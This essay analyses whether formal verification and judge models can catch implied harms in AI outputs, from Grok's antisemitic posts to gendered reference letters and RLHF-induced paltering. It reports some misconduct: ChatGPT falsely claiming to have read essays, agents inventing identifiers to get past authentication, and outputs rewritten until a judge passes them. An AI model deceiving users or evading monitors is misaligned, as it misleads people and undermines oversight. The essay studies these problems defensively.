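On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted about a screenshot of a woman it identified as Cindy Steinberg. An account with that name had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". According to CBS News, Grok's post condemned this as hate and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." PolitiFact explains that "every damn time" refers to an antisemitic meme that people sometimes use in response to Jewish surnames.

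When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. Grok praised Hitler in other posts that day and called itself "MechaHitler" in one of them.

A person using a dog whistle normally denies the coded meaning, as the AfD politician did after posting the juice box. Grok's reply instead stated the meaning openly, which removed any deniability. The reply shows that the model could connect the phrase with Jewish surnames, but it is weaker evidence of intent behind the original post, because a chatbot will usually produce an explanation for whatever a user asks about.

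xAI apologised. In the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, according to xAI, outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. One instruction told it to "follow the tone and context" of the user. As Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025) reports, xAI said that this had led Grok to stick to earlier posts in a thread instead of responding responsibly.

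If that explanation is accurate, nobody at xAI meant to insinuate anything about Jews. But a company that tells a chatbot to match the tone of whoever is talking to it should expect some of those people to be antisemites. The explanation also doesn't rule out the model as a partial cause. The instruction didn't contain the meme, so Grok must have got it from the model's training or from material it received with the thread.

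A list of banned words could have stopped "MechaHitler" and the praise of Hitler, though banning his name would also have blocked answers to history questions. The list would have missed "every damn time" unless somebody had added that phrase, and adding it would also have blocked harmless uses, such as complaints about a printer that keeps jamming.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the account appeared to have no connection with the woman in the screenshot. A fact-check could have caught the mistake of linking them, but correcting it would have left the remark about the surname in place, because "every damn time" contains no explicit claim to test.

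On the day of the posts, xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Such a filter would need to recognise the meme to stop the first post, but would have caught the later reply more easily because it mentioned Jews explicitly.

### Letters for Kelly and Joseph

Grok's phrase had a documented hateful meaning, but reference letters can convey bias through words that nobody would think of banning. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) tested letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. Some prompts contained only a simple description of the candidate, while others included personal information and experience. The researchers compared the letters' vocabulary, style and the details the models made up, and found significant gender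 bias in both models. The title illustrates the difference, since "warm" and "role model" are both compliments but suit different jobs.

A committee that wants a leader might prefer Joseph after reading two such letters, even if his record is no better than Kelly's. Checking each letter against the candidate's CV could catch invented achievements, but it would not flag "Kelly is a warm person", which may well be true. A list of banned words would miss it too, since it could not sensibly include "warm".

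One letter can't reveal the bias either. Suppose a model calls 60% of women and 30% of men "warm" when their CVs are identical. Kelly's letter would look normal, because many men would get the same compliment. To find the difference, someone has to generate many letters, changing only the names, and compare them. A program can do much of this, but the comparison describes the model's overall behaviour and doesn't show whether Kelly's own letter is unfair.

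If a teacher signs Kelly's letter, the committee will treat the teacher as the speaker. It will assume that someone who knows Kelly chose "warm" and decided not to call her brilliant. Like Felix's teacher, this one may convey a low opinion without having one. If the committee suspects that a model wrote the letter, it can infer less about the teacher's opinion from a missing compliment.

Both models are now old, so the study doesn't show how strong the bias is in letters people generate today. The bias is hard to find in a single letter, whichever model generated it.

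### True answers that mislead

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. As Stone and Stojnić describe, it praised essays that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." Checking that statement against the system's records could have shown that it was false. Later, ChatGPT said it had been unable to open an essay on Substack but could usually read posts on Medium. Even if that was generally true, it falsely implied that ChatGPT had read her Medium essays.

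Liang and colleagues tested whether training makes this kind of answer more common. In their simulated shop, an assistant had some or all of the information about each product, while the customer saw only the price. They compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers got the top rating for satisfaction. Paltering rose by 57.8% and claims without evidence by 55.6%.

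Plain falsehoods became more common too. When Llama 3 8B had information that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards it claimed the product had that feature. A program that compared answers with the product data could have caught these claims, but it would have missed an answer that praised a product's real strengths and didn't mention that the feature was missing.

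Paltering was also the most harmful kind of misleading language after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind lowered the value customers got from their decisions, holding the other kinds constant. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from claims without evidence stayed at about 0.55. Paltering misleads with true statements, so removing only the false statements from a chatbot's answers would leave it in place.

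The researchers also measured how far a model's explicit claims departed from its own estimates of what was true. Their "Bullshit Index" is

BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the probability that the model gives to a statement and whether it presents the statement as true. If a model claims only what it rates as probable and denies the rest, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If its claims have nothing to do with its estimates, the index is close to 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. But the index covers only explicit claims, so a model could get a low score while leaving out every inconvenient fact.

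The counts of paltering are less certain than those of false claims. A language model, o3-mini, labelled the answers, and people who did the same task hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a measure similar to κ. o3-mini matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always did so when at least 80% of people agreed. There therefore seem to be some clear cases of paltering and many that reasonable people would dispute. The models tested are also small and old, and the experiment doesn't show how often current chatbots mislead customers this way.

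A language model used as a judge may still check only whether a text is literally true. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral model often classified deceptive texts as truthful because their content was factually sound, and it tended to treat a statement of personal belief as a sign of sincerity. Such a judge would probably approve the answer about the fund's strong returns. Detecting the problem requires knowing that the investor had asked about safety and that the fund was risky.

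## Whether a formal property can cover implied content

A judge model that receives only the sentence about the fund can't tell that it misled the investor. This difficulty is the basis of a general argument against trying to prove that an AI system never implies anything forbidden:

1. A formal property of an output is a function of its text.
2. The same text can convey forbidden content in one setting and not in another.
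3. So no function of the text alone separates the forbidden uses from the innocent ones.
4. A function that also takes the setting as input has to include what readers know and which codes are in use.
5. That knowledge and those codes are open-ended, and they change.

If all five claims are true, nobody can write down a formal property that covers everything a text implies. But each faces a serious objection, and some of the objections suggest a weaker guarantee that might still be useful.

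### Testing the five claims

A formal property can concern many outputs at once, so the claim that it is a function of the text is too narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hyperproperties, which compare several runs of the same system. One example is the requirement that if two requests for a reference differ only in the candidate's name and gender, the letters must differ only in names and pronouns. This would rule out the gender bias in the letters for Kelly and Joseph.

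Another hyperproperty covers one kind of implied content completely. Let F(x, s) be a system's output when it receives the request x and has access to a secret s. The system satisfies non-interference if

F(x, s₁) = F(x, s₂) for every request x and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂.

Under non-interference, the output is the same whatever the secret is, so no reader can learn the secret from it by any hint or code. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes such properties as a classic way to keep secret data out of public outputs. But a system that has to answer questions about a confidential contract can't satisfy non-interference, and insults and threats don't depend on a secret. To prevent those, a checker has to examine what each output conveys, and the argument still applies to any checker that receives only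 the text.

People use the monkey emoji both to insult Black people and to comment on videos of monkeys, which supports the claim that the same text can be forbidden in one setting and innocent in another. A legislator can avoid this problem by forbidding the words themselves, as German law does with "Alles für Deutschland". But the rule then applies to what a text contains instead of what it conveys. This is a reason to accept a literal-content rule, but it doesn't provide a way to cover implied content.

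The claim that no function of the text separates the two uses is true by definition, because a function always gives the same answer for the same text. This only rules out perfect separation, though. If a text is forbidden in a share *q* of its uses, the best text-only rule is wrong in

min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

of them, because it treats every use like the more common kind. For a phrase that is hateful once in a hundred uses, a rule that always permits it is right 99% of the time, although it misses every hateful use.

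A designer who can't accept those misses can reject any text that might be forbidden in some setting. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a condition conservative, meaning that any output that meets it is safe, but some safe outputs may not meet it. So a guarantee is logically possible even for a function of the text alone, but its usefulness depends on how many harmless texts the function rejects.

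A checker often needs only a small part of the setting, which is an objection to the claim about readers' knowledge. The video and the comment were enough to interpret the Irish post, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. A hearer's expectations can also be formalized, since the Rational Speech Act model represents them as a number. It is harder to know in advance which facts to include. The case against Mugesera depended partly on the fact that boats can't travel along the Nyabarongo, and hardly anyone listing the facts relevant to incitement before the speech would have included it.

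As for the claim that codes are open-ended and change, only a finite number are in use at any time, and a developer could limit a guarantee to a short period and then renew it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how a guarantee weakens if its world model may become wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of *n* steps. The system is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

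(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step is a day and ε is 0.001, the guarantee falls to 97% after 30 days and 69% after a year. Renewing it monthly would therefore help a lot, if somebody updates the model each time. But the guarantee depends on ε being correct, and people who want to get past a filter can increase ε by inventing new codes, as 4chan's users did.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to prove a broader result: no formal specification can capture harm completely if harm is "external" to it. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are, on average, whether a situation is harmful. The mutual information I(O; M) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes, writing M for the information in the specification. Young's theorem is

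I(O; M) < H(O).

The proof is that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, so it can't exist.

Young's argument assumes what it sets out to prove. A specification can exactly match something outside it, as when a programmer copies a committee's complete list of banned words into a filter. If Young replied that the list is then no longer external, "external" would just mean "impossible to capture completely". The theorem also fails if no situation in the domain is harmful, because the entropy is then zero and mutual information can't be less than zero.

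Young proposes the ratio I(O; M) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values indicating more dangerous systems. But mutual information doesn't change if somebody swaps the labels. A filter that blocked every harmless text and passed every harmful one would score a perfect 1, because anyone who knew its decisions could work out which texts were harmful.

A more useful part of the paper concerns disagreement about meaning. Young defines the semantic entropy of a concept with possible meanings *m* as

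H = −Σ P(*m*) log P(*m*),

where P(*m*) is the share of people who understand it in that way. Applied to a slogan that half of its readers take as a threat and half as a call for equal rights, this gives one bit if the logarithm has base 2. If 90% of them agree, it gives about 0.47. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm if this number is above zero.

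But an exact rule is possible even when people disagree. A rule could forbid a slogan if more than a quarter of a defined audience takes it as a threat. It would have a definite answer for each slogan, although finding that answer would take a survey, like those courts use to decide whether an advertisement misleads shoppers. Young is right that a specification written once will miss unforeseen meanings, but this is because codes and knowledge change, which the theorem doesn't describe.

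### Safety for every possible reader

Requiring an output to be safe for all readers, including those nobody has thought of, fails as a way to avoid describing them, because some readers may have agreed in advance on a hidden meaning. In April 1775, Paul Revere arranged for lanterns in the steeple of a Boston church to tell colonists across the river how British troops were leaving the city. One lantern meant by land and two meant by water. Two lanterns don't resemble a boat, but the people watching had already agreed on what they meant.

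Any text can carry any message to a reader who has agreed on its meaning beforehand. Every text therefore conveys something forbidden to some possible reader. A rule that protects every possible reader must reject everything a system could output, and even its silence, because two people can also agree on what silence means.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At Level 5, a designer requires the system to be safe in every possible world instead of using a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this standard for sensors but say that nobody will be able to apply it to social phenomena.

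A defender of a formal property could exclude readers with private agreements. If two criminals have agreed that "The weather's lovely" is an order to attack, a chatbot that uses the phrase to describe a sunny day hasn't ordered anything. This exclusion seems fair, but "work" in Butare and "88" in a username also get their meanings from convention. The designer would have to decide how many people must know a code before it counts, and then find the codes that qualify.

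### A set of permitted readers

A more moderate approach is to describe a range of readers without predicting how any individual will react. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for people in general, because an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be out of reach. Their term is nondeterminism. The world model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. For an output *t* and a set of readers R, the condition is

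safe(*t*, *r*) for every *r* in R.

The model doesn't need the probability of each reaction, so the designer doesn't have to estimate anyone's priors. The result still depends on who is in R. "Let's go to work" passes if R contains only people who take "work" to mean a job, but fails if R also contains someone from the Butare crowd. A chatbot that used this larger R everywhere could never say the sentence to a team of builders. A designer can use different sets in different places, but then has to know who is reading and when a word acquired a new meaning.

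This problem is central to the dispute over guaranteed-safe AI and natural language. The critic Andrew Dickson uses the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A user might post its answer online or put it in a speech, so the developer can't know whose minds to model. Dickson also doubts that anyone can define misinformation precisely, because true statements and authentic photographs can mislead out of context.

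Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, thinks that its supporters call the approach important because current AI urgently needs guarantees, but switch to well-understood closed domains, which don't include natural language, when they argue that it is feasible. He also doubts that anyone can build a model that is both reliably conservative and useful. In his view, formal tools could add to current safety practice but would not provide the promised guarantee.

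Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, has replied that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, a model of readers could correctly include the possibility that somebody will take offence. It is much harder to know that a set of readers includes every relevant interpretation, because interpretations have no equivalent of a maximum temperature.

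Ammann agrees with the critics about chatbots. She thinks natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally, and recommends the approach for systems like electrical grids and supply chains. Supporters and critics still disagree about its value there, but neither side defends it as a way to make general-purpose chatbots safe.

The original paper was more ambitious, since its examples include an AI system that gives medical advice. For that system, the paper sketches a world model of the patient's body and environment but doesn't mention how the patient will interpret the advice. The statement "Most people recover without surgery" may be true and still lead a patient who needs surgery to refuse it.

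### A scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a safety specification that requires a chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, so that nobody has to trace the effects of each answer. A verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the model, which is difficult. They add that "harmful" is vague and that people disagree about edge cases, which is also true of "insulting".

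They rank specifications from Level 0 to Level 7. The table applies their scale to a rule against insulting users, including by implication.

| Level | Type of specification | What it could mean for implied insults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer relies on the model's training |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | A panel reads a sample of answers |
| 2 | A rule in natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A judge model applies "Don't insult the user, even indirectly" |
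| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A program checks for banned words |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks to represent some human concepts | A formal rule says "never send an insult to a customer", and a neural network decides what is an insult |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | AI proposes definitions of many kinds of insult, and people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts define every kind of insult exactly |
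| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want | The rule against insults is a small part of it |

Developers can already build the systems at Levels 2 and 4, because a neural network does the interpretation. Level 6 would require a definition that identifies implied insults by their words and settings. Grice's schema doesn't provide one, because it also produces implicatures that nobody draws.

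### A judge model as a predicate

Judge models complicate the claim that formal properties can't cover implied content. A judge model with fixed weights, fixed instructions and no randomness is a function from texts to "yes" or "no", so "the judge approves this text" is a formal property. If the judge also receives the conversation, the property can depend on that too. Modern judges recognise many implicatures, so this property covers implied content to some extent, but it is different from "this text insults nobody".

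A sound verifier never approves something that breaks the rule. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, says that soundness becomes probabilistic when the verifier is a learned judge. It also says that even strong learned verifiers wrongly approve too much to meet the paper's limit of less than 1% violations.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues' system accounts for mistakes by classifiers and judge models. It checks each action that an AI agent proposes, such as sending a file, against a policy written in a logical language. The system takes a probability from each classifier, rather than a "yes" or "no", and uses these probabilities to compute an upper limit on the probability that the action breaks the policy.

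In one example, a policy forbids an agent from sending certain data outside the company if a message behind the request refers to a particular firm. One message contains unreleased revenue figures under a project's code name, and another asks for a press release for "our upcoming investor call". Neither names the firm. A classifier estimates the probability of a reference to it at 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. A system that ignored every probability below 0.5 would let the agent send the data. But the probability that at least one message refers to the firm could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, so a system that adds the probabilities before applying the 0.5 limit would block the transfer.

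The sum is an upper limit whether or not the two messages are independent. If they were independent, the probability would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid assuming independence because mistakes often coincide. A redaction tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, and two judge models trained on similar text may miss the same codes. If each judge misses 5% of violations, together they miss 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they miss the same ones.

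This method shows which part of a system a proof covers. The upper limit is correct if the probabilities it starts from are correct. A classifier that has never encountered a code may give it a probability of 0.01, and the logic can't correct that error. The method also assumes that attackers can't change how often the classifiers fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues leave testing this to others. The assumption is doubtful for coded language, because people choose codes to make classifiers fail.

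### A judge checks a million outputs

Suppose a judge model checks a million outputs, of which 1,000 break a rule. It flags 95% of the outputs that break the rule (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly passes 99% of the rest (its specificity).

| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Judge passes it | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

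The judge misses 50 violations and flags 9,990 harmless outputs. If the developer blocks everything it flags, the share of violations among the outputs that reach users falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000, but the developer also blocks more than ten harmless outputs for each violation. Reviewing the flagged outputs by hand instead would take about 91 hours at 30 seconds each.

A judge with an overall sensitivity of 95% can also perform poorly on implied content. Suppose 900 violations are explicit and 100 are implied. A judge that finds 891 of the explicit ones and 59 of the implied ones has found 95% overall, but it has missed 41% of the implied violations and only 1% of the explicit ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for such differences by estimating a judge's error rates separately for different kinds of output. Someone still has to decide which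 kinds to separate and label enough examples of each.

### What a statistical guarantee assures

A developer can turn such results into a statistical guarantee. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing a classifier on examples with known answers and calculating a confidence limit for its failure rate. If the classifier misses 50 of 1,000 known violations, its measured failure rate is 5%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 6.3%. If a million outputs contain 1,000 violations, the developer should allow for about 63 misses.

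The developer may also want to know how many violations the system produces. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats a judge's answers as unreliable labels and corrects for its error rates, which it estimates from a small set of labelled examples. The basic correction is simple. If *a* is the share of outputs the judge flags, *s* is its sensitivity and *e* is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags, the share of violations is

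*p* = (*a* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

In the example, *p* = (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to *e* when violations are rare. If the developer had measured *e* as 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would have doubled to about 0.002, and at 1.1% it would have been negative. To estimate the rate of rare violations well, a developer needs a large set of harmless examples with reliable labels.

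Even with good measurements, the guarantee is only that violations are rare on average, as judged by the people who labelled the examples, so any particular output may still be unsafe. A mild insult and a call for murder count equally unless the developer measures them separately. If annotators disagree about what a text implies, the guarantee depends on which answer the developer treated as correct.

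The average also has to come from outputs like those the system will produce later. New coded language, or a system that learns to satisfy the judge, can quickly lower the judge's sensitivity without changing its score on the old examples. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so when an AI system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

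Simple repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95%, and a system rewrites a flagged message until the judge passes it, with every version still conveying the same insult. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

### Translating text into logic

Another approach uses a language model to translate a text into logical statements, which a solver then checks against a set of rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. An example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses a company's rule on parental leave:

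If an employee works full-time and has been there for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible.

An employee says that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. A chatbot answers that they can. The checks then work in two steps:

1. Several language models translate the conversation into variables: full-time is true, months of service are 18, and eligible is true.
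2. A solver checks whether the claim of eligibility follows from the rule, and returns "valid" because it does.

The second step is mathematically sound, but AWS warns that the language models may make mistakes in the first. The service therefore compares their translations and reports an ambiguity if too few agree. A customer can require more agreement, which reduces wrong translations but leaves more answers undecided. The models may still all read a sentence too literally, so their agreement doesn't prove that a translation is correct.

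A "valid" result also covers only what the variables represent. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The checks might approve this if the rules permit late homework with a doctor's note and no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service can return a warning that shows which part it couldn't translate. It supports only American English, can't reliably check encoded text, and reports problems without blocking the answer.

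Such checks can catch some misleading omissions. The chatbot might have told an employee who gave no details that they were eligible. The solver could then have returned two situations, one where this is true and one where it is false, and the chatbot could have asked how long the employee had worked there. This is possible because the rule lists everything that matters for eligibility.

The answer about the fund is harder to check. A bank could write a rule that a fund is suitable for cautious savers only if its risk is low, and the solver could then reject the claim that a risky fund is suitable. But the chatbot's answer stated only that returns had been strong. The solver can catch the problem only if the translation includes what the investor would infer, so a language model has to identify the implicature before the logical check begins.

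AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. A customer can't tell from this figure how many wrong or misleading responses the checks approve. In June 2026 the company added tools that refine the rules and the descriptions of variables, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). One tool reduces ambiguous translations, which helps when the models translate a sentence differently but not when they all leave out the same implication.

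*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of AI agents, and also concludes that specification is the bottleneck. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its translations were grammatically correct but only 24.8% had the correct meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these numbers are probably out of date. But even a perfect solver will accept a plan that satisfies the wrong specification.

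Developers can also check the translations, but this check has the same limits. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that solvers give rigorous feedback on only part of a translation. Language models can assess its whole meaning, but without a formal guarantee.

### Restricting what the system may do

Most recent work on formal guarantees for language models concerns what agents do rather than what their words convey. Dantas and colleagues left out studies of chatbot safety that didn't involve planning. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify an agent's proposed tool calls. A tool call is a structured command, such as one to send a particular file to a particular address. A program can check the file and the address exactly, regardless of what anyone might infer from them.

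Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure a good result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication, and found other unsafe routes after the monitor blocked the direct one. In another study, Agent-C prevented violations while the model was generating its commands. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. The review rates the evidence for most of the field's main findings as very uncertain, since each rests on one or two studies.

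The same difficulty arises when a tool call contains free text. A verifier can prove that an agent e-mails only people on an approved list, but the e-mails can still insult them.

A developer can also restrict the text, for example by having a robot that installs solar panels speak to people only from a fixed script. If the script has 200 sentences, people can check each one, and a program can prove that the robot never says anything else. That proof doesn't show that each sentence is safe as an answer to every question. If a financial chatbot were restricted in the same way, "The fund returned 8% last year" could be true and on its approved list, and still mislead an investor who had asked whether the fund was safe. To prevent this, the developer would have to approve pairs of questions and answers, and decide what the system should do when a question isn't on the list.

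This suits a bank's telephone menu or a form that accepts only certain answers. It isn't an option for a general chatbot, which people use because it can respond to questions nobody has prepared for.

The strictest version permits only one answer to each question. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one. A system could then hide a message only in its choice between answering and refusing. That choice carries at most one bit, which was enough for Revere's signal to distinguish land from water.
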